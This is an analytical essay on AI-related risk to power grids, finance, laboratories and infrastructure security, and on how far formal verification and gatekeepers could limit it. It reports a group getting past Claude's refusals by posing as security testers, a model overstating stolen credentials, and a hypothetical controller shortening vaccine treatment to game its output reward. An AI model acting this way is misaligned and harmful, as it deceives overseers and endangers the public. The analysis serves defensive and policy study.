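Finance looks similar. In October 2026 the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority published a survey of 196 firms, of which 86% used AI. Among the 105 that answered the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out, and 2% reported agents with broad autonomy, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The surveyed firms are not a representative sample of the sector, but the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) also finds that trading firms use their more autonomous AI mainly for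 research, coding support and surveillance.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded in April 2026 that firms had not yet adopted AI in ways that present systemic risk, according to The Corporate Law Journal's *FPC’s April Warning*. The Bank's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* adds that the risks are likely to increase, "potentially rapidly".

Software that only informs operators can also help cause a blackout. On 14 August 2003, the alarm software in an Ohio utility's control room stopped working without warning the staff. For more than an hour they didn't know that their lines were failing, and the cascade that followed cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The alarm software was a conventional program, but an AI adviser that wrongly reported a healthy network would mislead operators in the same way. A rule that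 requires proofs only for closed-loop control would exempt such an adviser.

### A grid that loses control of its voltage

Suppose an AI controller runs a national grid on a mild, sunny spring day. Solar output is high and demand is low, so the controller shuts down several gas plants to save fuel. Those plants had also been absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the network without doing useful work and raises the voltage when too much builds up. Voltage starts to climb, and a solar farm's protective equipment disconnects it to prevent damage. If the farm had also been absorbing reactive power, voltage climbs further and the next farm disconnects. The loss of generation lowers the grid's frequency, and automatic systems respond by cutting off some customers. That lightens the load on the lines and can push voltage higher still.

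A similar cascade, without any AI at the controls, blacked out Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. In its final report, published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, a 49-member expert panel blamed many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power, differences in how voltage was regulated, and rapid disconnections of generators in Spain. The cascade took roughly 90 seconds, and the two countries lost their entire load, about 31,500 megawatts in total, according to the trade publication Digital Substation.

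The case shows how easily a reasonable specification can miss the danger. Engineers usually worry about voltage falling too low, and a controller proven to keep voltage from dropping below its minimum could have followed the Iberian sequence up to the collapse. The specification could just as easily require an upper limit and a reserve of equipment able to absorb reactive power. A controller that decides every five minutes, or a backup on the same schedule, might not make a single decision during a 90-second cascade. The gatekeeper therefore has to reject the earlier command to shut down the gas plants unless it comes with a proof that the remaining network would survive a sudden loss of generation.

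Grid operators already apply a version of this rule: they normally plan so that the system survives the loss of any single large component. Verification could extend the check to combinations of failures that nobody has time to simulate one by one.

The proof would still depend on how the world model describes equipment that other companies own. If the model assumes that solar farms stay connected up to a certain voltage, but their owners have set the protection to trip at a lower one, the proof will not hold when the voltage reaches the lower setting. ENTSO-E described the Iberian blackout as the first of its kind, so nobody could have estimated its probability from earlier cases. A world model that listed possible behaviours without probabilities would have covered it only if someone had thought to include many generators tripping together on high voltage, as engineers will now do. Yu suggests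 training AI on simulations of rare events such as this blackout, but that would also help only with events that people have already seen or imagined.

### Trading and lending systems that react alike

Verification is well suited to the financial failures that start in one firm. On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on its servers, but a technician left the old code on one of the eight. That server sent millions of unwanted orders to the market, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, according to a 2013 order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The specification is short, requiring only that a program never buy more shares for a customer than the customer ordered. A proof about the new code would not have helped, because the faulty server wasn't running it, but a gatekeeper that checked every program's orders before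 they reached the exchange would have.

Payment systems are an even better fit for verified AI, because every debit must match a credit and nobody should pay the same bill twice. The Bank of England's report cites an IMF analysis that found a tension, since payment infrastructure needs predictable outcomes and AI systems are probabilistic. A gatekeeper would let the AI propose a payment, then apply fixed rules to approve or reject it.

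Markets can crash even when every program is working as intended. On 6 May 2010 an investment fund used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Staff of the two American market regulators reconstructed the crash in a joint report that September. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Fast traders bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. At their lowest point, American share prices were down about 9% on the day. Prices began to recover after the exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds.

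The selling program did what its owner had asked. A proof that it kept to 9% of volume would have been correct but wouldn't have prevented the crash. A better specification would have included a minimum price and a maximum speed. But guaranteeing that a firm's sales will never set off a crash requires a world model of how every other trader will respond. Traders also respond differently once they know the rule, whereas the physics of a power line stays the same. The Bank of England says autonomous systems are difficult to validate and bound in markets where economic relationships change quickly.

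AI might make the collective danger worse. In *Agents of change*, a speech to central bankers, Breeden (2026) warned that agents responding alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility in a crisis. Buying models from different suppliers may not prevent this. Members of an expert group convened by the Bank of England noted that failures can coincide across firms even when the underlying models differ (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, February 2026).

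Lending could go wrong by the same mechanism, but more slowly. Suppose most banks assess borrowers with models from a few suppliers. When a downturn begins, the models lower their ratings of small companies within days of one another. Banks refuse to renew loans, some companies fail, and the data on those failures appear to confirm the lower ratings. Each model may still meet a specification that limits expected losses on new loans, since refusing loans is the surest way to limit them. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* points out that firms' collective behaviour can cause instability even where supervisors manage the risks to each firm well.

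Reliance on a few suppliers makes this scenario plausible. In the British survey, the three largest providers of AI models accounted for 54% of firms' relationships with model providers, according to Lewis Silkin. For their most important third-party systems, 81% of firms relied on the vendor's assurances and contract terms, Legal 500 reports. A proof that a bank can check for itself would be better than a vendor's promise about one system, but it would not show what happens when the bank's competitors buy the same system.

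For the collective case, a guarantee fits most naturally at the exchange, which processes every order on its market. The five-second pause in 2010 worked without any understanding of why prices were falling. Breeden raises the possibility of guardrails that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Members of the expert group doubted that existing arrangements will be fast enough because, according to the same minutes, agents shorten decision times in ways that challenge kill switches. Verification can help because an automatic pause is a simple rule, and engineers can prove that it triggers within a set time.

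### Laboratories and drug plants

There is less public evidence on how far AI controls laboratories and drug plants than on how far it controls grids and banks. But handing control to AI would take a smaller technical step there, because robots already handle samples and industrial software already controls temperature and pressure. Letting an AI choose the settings would complete the automation.

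An AI controller could run a vaccine plant that grows a live virus and then kills it with a chemical. If the controller is rewarded for output, it might learn that a shorter treatment still passes the plant's tests, and then shorten the treatment further with each batch. Because the tests examine only small samples, a batch containing a few live particles could eventually pass, and the plant would ship it.

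A similar failure happened in 1955 without any AI. Manufacturers of the first polio vaccine in the United States calculated how long to treat each batch with formaldehyde by assuming that it destroys the virus at a steady rate. At Cutter Laboratories in California, virus particles survived inside sediment, where the formaldehyde did not reach them. The vaccine caused a polio outbreak, and ten people died. A proof that used the manufacturers' assumption as its world model would have certified the deadly batches.

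A good specification here sets physical conditions that instruments can measure, such as a minimum treatment time and concentration, and requires a filter that removes sediment first. It also requires a person's approval for any change to the recipe. These limits are conservative and reduce output, but they avoid the much harder task of proving that a substance is harmless in the human body.

The same approach suits laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. In 1979 a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores that killed at least 66 people. According to a former senior official in the Soviet programme, workers had removed a clogged exhaust filter and not replaced it. A gatekeeper can enforce the rule that the fans never run unless the pressure across the filter is in the normal range, whatever the AI believes about the microbe. The rule can't prevent a tear in a technician's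 glove, or stop a harmless-looking organism from becoming dangerous during an experiment and leaving the building under looser rules. The second case matters more if the laboratory's AI designs its own experiments, because the AI would then be producing organisms that the world model doesn't describe.

### What such failures have cost

The table gives the toll of five past failures. None involved AI in the modern sense.

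| Failure | Deaths | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| North American blackout, August 2003 | About 90 extra deaths in New York City | $4–10 billion in the United States |
| Texas winter outages, February 2021 | 246 | $80–130 billion |
| Iberian blackout, April 2025 | 8 reported; about 167 extra deaths in Spain | Billions of euros |
| Market crash, 6 May 2010 | None known | Prices mostly recovered within the hour |
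| Knight Capital, August 2012 | None known | Over $460 million |

The figures for the 2003 losses come from the joint American and Canadian task force that investigated the blackout, and the Texas figures come from the state health department and the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas.

Estimates of deaths from the 2025 Iberian blackout depend heavily on how the deaths are counted. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) compared actual deaths with the number expected without the outage, based on daily deaths since 2010. It found 167 extra deaths in Spain over the day of the blackout and the next two days, with a plausible range of 28 to 300. It found no clear excess in Portugal, or in Spain over the whole week, perhaps because some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have. *Exploring all-cause mortality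 surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) put the excess in Spain at 147, with a range that includes zero.

The lowest threshold for a catastrophe is 50 deaths. A repeat caused by AI would pass it on the central estimate of excess deaths, but not on the eight reported deaths. Every count of the deaths in Texas is above 50, and the damage there may also have reached $100 billion.

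Texas, however, is a poor example of a controller's failure. Extreme cold froze gas wells and power plants, and more than 4.5 million people lost power, some of them for days. The operator ordered the cuts to stop the whole grid from collapsing, which it later said had been less than five minutes away. No proof about a controller could have supplied the missing electricity. The case matters because it shows the harm a grid failure can do in dangerous weather, whereas the Iberian blackout came on a mild day.

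### Could one of these failures kill a million people?

The Texas outages give a rough idea of how large a blackout would have to be to kill a million people. If all 246 deaths are attributed to the outages, about 55 people died per million who lost power. If everyone on Earth lost power in the same conditions, that rate would give about 450,000 deaths. Journalists who compared total deaths in Texas with normal years put the toll nearer 700, which would raise the worldwide figure to about 1.3 million. Even on the higher count, a million deaths from similar outages would require most of the world to lose power at once, in dangerous cold.

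This arithmetic assumes that harm grows in proportion to the number of people affected, and a long outage would break that assumption. Hospital generators typically have fuel for a few days. Water pumps stop, food spoils, and outside help becomes scarce if the neighbours are also without power. A million deaths could follow if four conditions coincided:

- The outage lasts for weeks, probably because it has destroyed large transformers, which can take more than a year to replace.
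- It covers a region too large for its neighbours to supply.
- It comes during extreme heat or cold.
- Emergency deliveries of fuel, water and food fail.

Existing protections work against the first two conditions. Relays cut off customers to protect equipment, which is why a cascade normally leaves a grid without power but undamaged. Spain had restored about 99% of its demand by seven the next morning, Konstantinoudis and Riou note. Operators keep some plants that can start without outside power, and they can disconnect many networks from their neighbours to contain a collapse. The Iberian failure briefly disturbed only a small area of France, according to TSCNET's *Expert Panel Final Report on 28 April 2025 Blackout*. In *NESO’s North Hyde report*, the UK government still considers a total failure of supply in Great Britain unlikely and judges the British system highly resilient to the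 factors that influenced the Iberian collapse.

AI could weaken these protections mainly by making grids more alike. If dozens of countries bought the same controller, one faulty update or one unforeseen heatwave could make all their grids fail together. Breeden cites the precedent of the 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike, which disrupted businesses around the world. An accident would also have to defeat relays that work independently of the controller, and it is less likely than an attacker to disable both at the same time. An AI's accidental mistake on the grid therefore looks very unlikely to kill a million people. The worst accidents at other utilities may be deadlier. Estimates of the deaths from the 1975 failure of China's Banqiao dam range from 26,000 to more than 200,000.

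A financial crash is even less likely to kill a million people directly. Researchers have attributed about 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America to the recession that followed the 2008 crisis, and that crisis was far deeper than any crash that trading programs have caused. Exchanges can pause trading and cancel erroneous trades, and central banks can lend to solvent banks. A crash can still count as a catastrophe in the surveys, though, because their financial threshold is $100 billion, a small sum in finance. Much of the weight that a survey gives to this pathway may reflect that threshold alone.

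Laboratories are the exception because an escaped virus multiplies and its release can't be undone, whereas a blackout can spread no further than the network and power can be restored by restarting plants. The influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977 was almost identical to strains from the early 1950s, so many scientists suspect that it came from a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. It killed roughly 700,000 people. An AI running experiments on transmissible viruses could plausibly kill more than a million people through one mistake. Containment rules, staff vaccination and the small number of laboratories doing such work make this improbable, but the harm would not depend on several other things going wrong at once.

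### How much of the pathway begins inside a designated deployment

No survey or incident record gives *s* for this pathway, so the values that follow are a judgement. The pathway consists of accidents in which an AI's mistake disables or misdirects a grid, a financial system, a laboratory or a drug plant. Most, but not all, would begin with the AI that runs the affected system or site. A general-purpose coding agent might introduce a fault into software that thousands of companies use. A chatbot might give a technician in a small university laboratory the wrong instructions. Control of the grid is also spreading to equipment far from any control room. Researchers at PSAL Oxford, the group behind SAGEflex, have shown that AI data centres could help stabilise a grid's frequency by using learned controllers to adjust the power drawn by their chips. A fault in thousands of such controllers would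 start outside the grid operator's own systems.

A low value for *s* is 0.5. It assumes that regulators designate only the obvious places, such as control rooms, exchanges and large drug plants, and that about half of the expected harm starts in shared software, home devices, investment funds or smaller laboratories. A high value is 0.9. It assumes that regulators also designate the companies that manage home devices and every laboratory that works with transmissible pathogens, and that gatekeepers check both an AI's commands and human commands that follow its advice. The remaining tenth of the harm would come mostly from faults in shared software that no on-site gatekeeper examines.

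A market crash caused by certified trading programs counts towards *s* even if every program met its specification. Because the proofs could not prevent the crash, it lowers *e*, not *s*. For events that kill more than a million people, laboratory accidents make up most of the pathway. The value is then probably nearer 0.5, since the mistake may happen in a laboratory that nobody thought to designate, or in one that relied on a general-purpose model for its plan.

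## Cyberattacks on infrastructure

An attack on a power grid usually begins on computers that the grid's operator has never heard of and spreads through other people's machines to the system that runs the grid, where accidents usually begin.

### From the attacker's AI to the circuit breaker

Suppose a hostile group wants to black out a city in January. The group runs a general-purpose AI agent on rented servers and tells it to find a way into the local electricity company. The agent collects employees' names, scans the company's internet-facing machines for known flaws and writes convincing emails that link to a fake login page. One employee enters a password there, which gives the group access to the office network, where staff handle email, invoices and customer accounts.

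Office computers normally can't open a circuit breaker, because the commands travel on a separate control network between the control room and the substations. The control network usually has some connections to other networks, because managers want live figures and outside engineers log in to maintain equipment. The agent looks for one of these connections and for credentials that work on it. It could also bypass the office network by breaking into a supplier that maintains software for many utilities.

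Once on the control network, the group can open breakers and cut the city's power, either by taking over an operator's workstation or by sending commands straight to equipment in a substation. To keep the power off for more than a few hours, the group has to destroy equipment or wipe the software that operators need for recovery.

| Stage | Role of the grid's designated deployment | Would a verified controller help? | Would verified security software help? |
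|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation on rented servers | None | No | No |
| Entry to the office network | None | No | Against software flaws, not against stolen passwords |
| Entry through a supplier | None | No | Against forged updates, not against the supplier's own valid access |
| Crossing to the control network | Target | No | Yes, unless the attacker uses a permitted connection |
| Commands to equipment | Target, or passage if a gatekeeper checks every command | Only with such a gatekeeper | Against commands from unauthorised machines |
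| Blackout and damage | Target | It may keep the outage from spreading | No |

A controller proven to keep the grid running after the sudden loss of any large component would offer some protection even if an attacker caused the loss. The protection is limited because an attacker who knows how much the reserves can cover will try to disconnect more than that. The direct share does not count this protection.

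### Two different proofs

The last two columns of the table are easy to confuse. A proof about a controller covers only the commands the controller issues, so a verified controller would not stop the January attackers from opening the breakers. A proof about security software covers access. It might show, for instance, that no message from the office network reaches the control network unless it is on a permitted list. Even a flawless firewall, the program that decides which messages may cross between two networks, will not stop a controller from shutting down the wrong plants in a heatwave.

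A gatekeeper can connect the two if every command has to pass through it, whether the command comes from the AI, a person or an intruder. But operators need a way to overrule the gatekeeper, as the *GURU* design requires, because a crew may have to cut a line immediately to save someone's life. An attacker who steals an operator's credentials may also gain the override. Requiring a second person's approval before anyone disconnects thousands of customers would help, but operators sometimes have to disconnect that many within seconds to save the rest of the grid.

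A gatekeeper in the control room also can't check a command that malware issues from inside a substation. Checking such commands would require a small gatekeeper next to the equipment at every site, and each one would have to evaluate commands from local readings, without data on the state of the whole network.

An intruder can also feed the gatekeeper false data. The Stuxnet malware showed operators recordings of normal readings while it damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010. A verified controller that received false readings could take a harmful step with a valid certificate, because its world model assumes that the sensors are roughly right. The risk would then pass through the grid, but verification would probably fail to stop the harm. A monitor that compares readings with predictions makes this deception harder, unless the false readings fit the predictions as well as real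 ones would.

### Ukraine and Colonial Pipeline

The power cut in Ukraine on 23 December 2015 was the first publicly attributed to a cyberattack. The attackers had used deceptive emails to get into electricity companies' office networks at least six months earlier, according to the Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016). They cut power to about 225,000 customers of three distribution companies, according to the SANS security training institute and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre. Tripwire reported that American investigators concluded the attackers had probably obtained valid credentials beforehand and used them to operate the breakers remotely. The companies restored power within a few hours, eWeek reported, although destructive programs had erased much of their data.

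The grid was only a target in this attack, and it would still have been one if a verified AI had been balancing it. A gatekeeper that checked every command might have stopped the attackers, but only if its specification prohibited disconnecting large numbers of customers when the network is healthy, and only if it applied that rule to people as well as to the AI.

A second attack, in December 2016, blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. E-ISAC and SANS's *ICS Defense Use Case No. 6* (2017) describes the malware reportedly used in it, which could send commands to substation equipment with no one at an operator's screen, so a gatekeeper in the control room would have had no commands to refuse. In a 2019 analysis, Joe Slowik of the industrial security company Dragos argued that the attackers had also tried to disable protective relays so that equipment would be damaged when operators restored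 power. That part failed, but it was a deliberate attempt to remove the protection that limits damage from accidental blackouts.

The Colonial Pipeline attack shows how much harm attackers can do without reaching a control system. The company's 5,500-mile pipeline carries up to 3 million barrels of fuel a day from Texas to New York. After discovering on 7 May 2021 that a criminal gang had attacked its business systems, the company shut the pipeline for five days as a precaution, according to Elgan (2022). The gang had reportedly used a stolen password for an old remote-access account. Chief executive Joseph Blount confirmed that the account required only a password, in an exchange recorded in the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Portman Presses President and CEO of Colonial Pipeline on Gaps in Cybersecurity*.

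A verified AI in charge of Colonial's pumps would have made no difference, because the pumps were working. But Fortune (2021) reported that Blount told senators he had feared far worse consequences, given the uncertainty at the time. With a proof that nothing could cross from the business network to the pumps, he might have kept the fuel flowing. That proof would have come from verified security software. The business systems would still have needed repair, so the pipeline might have stopped anyway.

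### What AI attackers can do at each stage

The best evidence about AI in real intrusions comes from the early stages of an attack. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, using its Claude models against about 30 organisations. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work and people approved the main steps. Finding and exploiting one flaw took Claude one to four hours and the human operator two to ten minutes. The group got past Claude's refusals by claiming to work for security firms testing defences. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude sometimes claimed to have credentials that didn't work, so people had to check its results. The targets included chemical manufacturers, but the group sought information and did not try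 to damage a plant.

Attackers with fewer resources have since adopted the same method. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The attackers include state espionage groups, criminal gangs and a lone hacktivist who used stolen access to AI models to run a month-long campaign. One criminal broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, an example of the supplier route. Anthropic can observe only the use of its own models, and it selected these cases because they were notable, so they are weak evidence of how common such attacks are.

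The case that came closest to industrial equipment was in Mexico, where an unknown attacker broke into several government bodies, including a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area, between December 2025 and February 2026. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reconstructs the intrusion from more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. The attacker had asked Claude to explore the utility's office network. Claude found a server that linked this network to the control systems, recognised it as a valuable target and tried long lists of likely passwords. None worked, so an ordinary login page was enough to stop the attempt, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the control systems. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026) reports that the attacker had shown no meaningful knowledge of industrial equipment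 and had not told Claude to look for any. Dragos stresses that the AI made the attack faster but contributed no new technique against industrial systems.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses simulated networks to test what an attacker who is already inside can do. In one simulated corporate network, a full takeover takes 32 steps, about 20 hours of work for a human expert. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, became the first to complete it in April 2026, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing an average of 22 steps per attempt. The model failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial site. It got stuck in the office part, so the test gave little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports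 that a month later, a newer version of the model completed the first network in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

AISI's networks were small and had no defenders, and the model started with access and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) suggests that defenders matter, since its AI attackers succeeded 41–100% of the time against undefended networks and 0–55% of the time once AI agents were defending them. In one military scenario, the defending agent kept the attacker out of all 15 machines. Every time an attacker moved successfully from one machine to another, it used credentials.

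Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude Sonnet 4 in summer 2025 to re-enact attacks on a detailed model of a water treatment plant. According to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*, they estimated that this took three hours instead of several weeks. They had built tools for Claude in advance and their purpose was defensive, so an outsider would probably save less time.

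Finding unknown flaws has been the hardest skill to replace. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from a general instruction. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model broke out of a hardened web browser and, separately, gained full control of a hardened operating system, both times through previously unknown flaws. These are common products with publicly available code or copies to practise on. An attacker may find it much harder to obtain the controllers used in a particular power plant.

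OpenAI limits access to Astra's most advanced cyber skills, and the model refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests designed to trick it. Some experts doubt that such models are as dangerous as their makers claim. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collects the public evidence on Mythos, including the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. That comparison suggests that Anthropic's model isn't unique, but if two companies have reached this level, restricting one model won't keep the capability from attackers for long.

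### What engineers have proved about software

Formal verification is most useful against an AI's skill at finding exploitable flaws, because a program proven to have no flaws of a certain kind leaves none of that kind to find. The standard example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof that its code, about 8,700 lines, does what its specification requires. With such a kernel, an intruder who takes over one program can reach another only if the system's designers have given the first program permission.

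HACMS, a project of the American defence research agency DARPA, tested verified software on vehicles. Its engineers rebuilt critical software on a small drone and a helicopter, partly on top of seL4, and professional attackers then tried to break in. In one test the attackers started with full control of the helicopter's camera software. They could crash it but could not reach the flight controls. Ammann cites the project as proof that verified components can hold up under sustained attack on real systems. The project is stronger evidence than a laboratory demonstration, although the attackers had limited time and faced systems that the engineers had redesigned from the start.

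These results depend on assumptions that an attacker can try to break:

- **Hardware.** The 2009 seL4 proof assumed that the processor behaves as its manual describes.
- **Supporting code.** It also took for granted the compiler, which translates source code for the processor, and the code that starts the machine. Later proofs removed the compiler from this list for some processors.
- **Configuration.** Isolation holds only if engineers have given each program the right permissions.
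- **Timing.** The basic proof does not rule out that one program learns another's secrets by measuring how long operations take.
- **Everything else.** A proof about the kernel does not cover the programs that run on it. In HACMS, engineers verified selected components, not every line of the helicopter's software.

Dalrymple has proposed a formally verified firewall, which would apply the method to infrastructure. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires for connections that now run over the internet. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple describes securing these connections from point to point as his leading idea for a first demonstration. A firewall is a good candidate because it is small and its job is easy to state. Attackers also study firewalls closely. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a group, including two undergraduates,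 that used Claude to search network appliances for unknown flaws and found more than a dozen possible ones in a month.

A proof about such a firewall would have to assume that the encryption is sound, that the keys remain secret, and that the right people own and control the computers at both ends. The attackers in Ukraine in 2015 would have got through the firewall, because they operated the breakers through legitimate remote access with valid credentials. The finding about credentials in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* also supports this. Verified software would therefore push attackers from exploiting software flaws towards using stolen credentials. That still helps, because companies can protect logins with physical security keys and can notice unusual ones, but it helps less than eliminating intrusions would.

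Verified software has remained rare because it takes so much labor. The seL4 project took about 20 person-years, or roughly 435 lines per person-year. At that rate, a million lines of utility software would take 2,300 person-years, and Ammann notes that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with size. The hope is that AI can write the proofs. ARIA's September 2026 call for proposals offers funding to teams that use AI to build security components with machine-checked proofs, under "clearly stated threat models and assumptions". A separate team attacks the results. The outcome will show whether the approach works for software that companies already use, which HACMS did not test.

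### How large an attack could become

No known cyberattack has caused $100 billion of damage, and none has clearly killed 50 people. The costliest was probably NotPetya in 2017, which spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and disabled companies around the world. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion. NotPetya got in through a supplier and, like the attack on Colonial Pipeline, did its harm in business systems.

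The probability of a larger attack is hard to estimate. *Business Blackout*, a 2015 scenario by Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge, describes an attack that damages 50 generators and leaves 93 million people in the north-eastern United States without power. It puts the cost to the economy at $243 billion, and at over $1 trillion in the worst version. Those losses would be well above the financial threshold for a catastrophe. At the death rates estimated for the 2021 Texas outages, however, a blackout on this scale would kill between 5,000 and 14,500 people. To kill a million, it would have to kill more than one in every hundred people affected.

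Attackers can deliberately combine problems that would coincide in an accident only by bad luck. They can wait for the coldest week, strike again as crews restore power, and attack the telephone network the crews rely on. They can also try to destroy equipment. In 2007, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory showed this was possible by wrecking a diesel generator with remote commands. But utilities use different equipment in different configurations, so attackers have had to study each one separately. The attackers who cut power at three Ukrainian companies for a few hours in 2015 spent at least six months preparing.

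AI could weaken that protection more than any other. In the Mexican case, a model made sense of an industrial system within hours for someone who knew nothing about it, and Anthropic now argues that obscurity no longer protects anything connected to the internet. If many copies of an agent can each study a different utility, a shortage of skilled people would no longer limit how many grids fail at once. The remaining limits are repair crews who can close breakers by hand, as Ukraine's did, control systems with no internet connection, and the attackers' own motives. Criminals want a ransom from a company that still works, and a state that destroyed another's grid in winter would risk war.

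A cyberattack that does $100 billion of damage looks plausible within a decade. One that kills a million people would need a sustained campaign against many utilities, probably by a state and probably during a war. An attack on infrastructure is unlikely to kill a tenth of humanity by itself, though it could be one part of a larger disaster.

### Where blocked attackers would go

Attackers can respond to a gatekeeper by finding another way into the same grid or by choosing another victim. The criminals in Anthropic's cases scanned the internet for anyone with a weakness, and one of them ran the same attack, with small changes, against about thirty AI companies in four days. Attackers like these can skip a well-protected utility and attack someone else. A state that wants to black out a particular country can't switch to another country's grid, but it can attack gas supplies, telephone networks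 or devices in people's homes. One group in the 2026 report claimed that it could control the charging current of electric cars owned by an energy company's customers. If true, an attacker could disturb a grid this way with commands that never pass through a controller's gatekeeper.

For this pathway, the low value of *s* is 0.05. It assumes that gatekeepers check only the AI's own commands, so attackers who log in as staff or command equipment directly bypass them. That leaves the small share of attacks that work by deceiving or taking over the controller.

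The high value is 0.4. It assumes that regulators require a gatekeeper next to the equipment to check every command, human or automatic, and another to check every large payment. Payments are included because thieves have to send instructions through the system they rob. In 2016, a group with Bangladesh Bank's credentials ordered transfers of nearly $1 billion and stole $81 million. Most of the remaining 0.6 is harm like that from the Colonial Pipeline and NotPetya attacks, in offices, hospitals and factories that no one would designate as high-stakes. For attacks that kill very large numbers of people, the high value is closer to 0.6, because destroying a grid's equipment remotely requires sending it commands, which the gatekeeper would check.

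The displacement values are guesses with little evidence behind them. The low value, 0.3, applies to a state that wants to harm one particular country, where every large utility has adopted verification and the other routes of attack are slower and more likely to fail. The high value, 0.9, applies to criminals and other attackers who would accept a different victim, and to a country that protects its grid but not its water, gas and telephones.

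## Biological weapons made with AI help

A cyberattack can be carried out entirely on computers, but a biological attack requires somebody to obtain material, grow an organism and release it. Companies and laboratories control some of those steps, so the risk from biological weapons can pass through a designated deployment more often than the risk from cyberattacks.

A biological attack could also kill far more people than a blackout. In August 2026 analysts at RAND, an American policy research institute, published a report on AI-aided attacks about ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic or worse, according to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026). The World Health Organization estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths in the first two years of COVID-19, so an attack ten times as deadly might kill about 150 million people.

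### Five steps from intention to release

Someone with no training in biology who wants to start an epidemic has to decide on a plan, choose or design an organism, acquire materials, produce the organism in a usable form and release it. A chatbot can help at nearly every step, but a designated deployment can block the attempt only at the middle steps.

| Step | Help from a general-purpose system | Designated deployment that may be a passage |
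|---|---|---|
| Intention | May make the project look feasible | None |
| Design | Explains published research, drafts plans and finds errors in them | None |
| Acquisition | Helps to plan purchases | DNA-synthesis companies, makers of benchtop synthesisers, other suppliers |
| Production | Answers questions about failed experiments | Contract and cloud laboratories, or a licensed laboratory where the attacker works |
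| Release | Helps to plan | None |

DNA-synthesis companies make DNA to order, while a benchtop synthesiser lets customers make it in their own laboratories. A contract laboratory runs experiments for paying clients. A cloud laboratory uses robots to carry out instructions that clients send over the internet.

Specialised biological software can also propose new designs, and RAND's analysts worry that oversight is weakest while the work is still on a computer. An AI agent with a harmful goal of its own would have to get through the same steps. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that any agent has started such a project.

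### What the trials have measured

Chatbots do very well on written questions about biology. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a post for METR (2026), which evaluates AI models. The post is by an organiser of a later laboratory trial that was meant to find out whether beginners could turn such knowledge into results.

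*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the best chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to use.

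The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks, which four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) achieved. With so few successes, the true ratio of the chatbot group's success rate to the other group's could be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks and estimated that chatbots make success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis because so few participants had completed the central tasks, so it deserves less weight than the one they had planned.

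A 1.42-fold gain per task would matter if it compounded, since three in a row would multiply to almost threefold. The main result shows no sign of compounding, but it is too imprecise to rule out a doubling. Active Site, which ran the trial, notes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could have swung the result. There were signs of modest help, with the chatbot group ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, although both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

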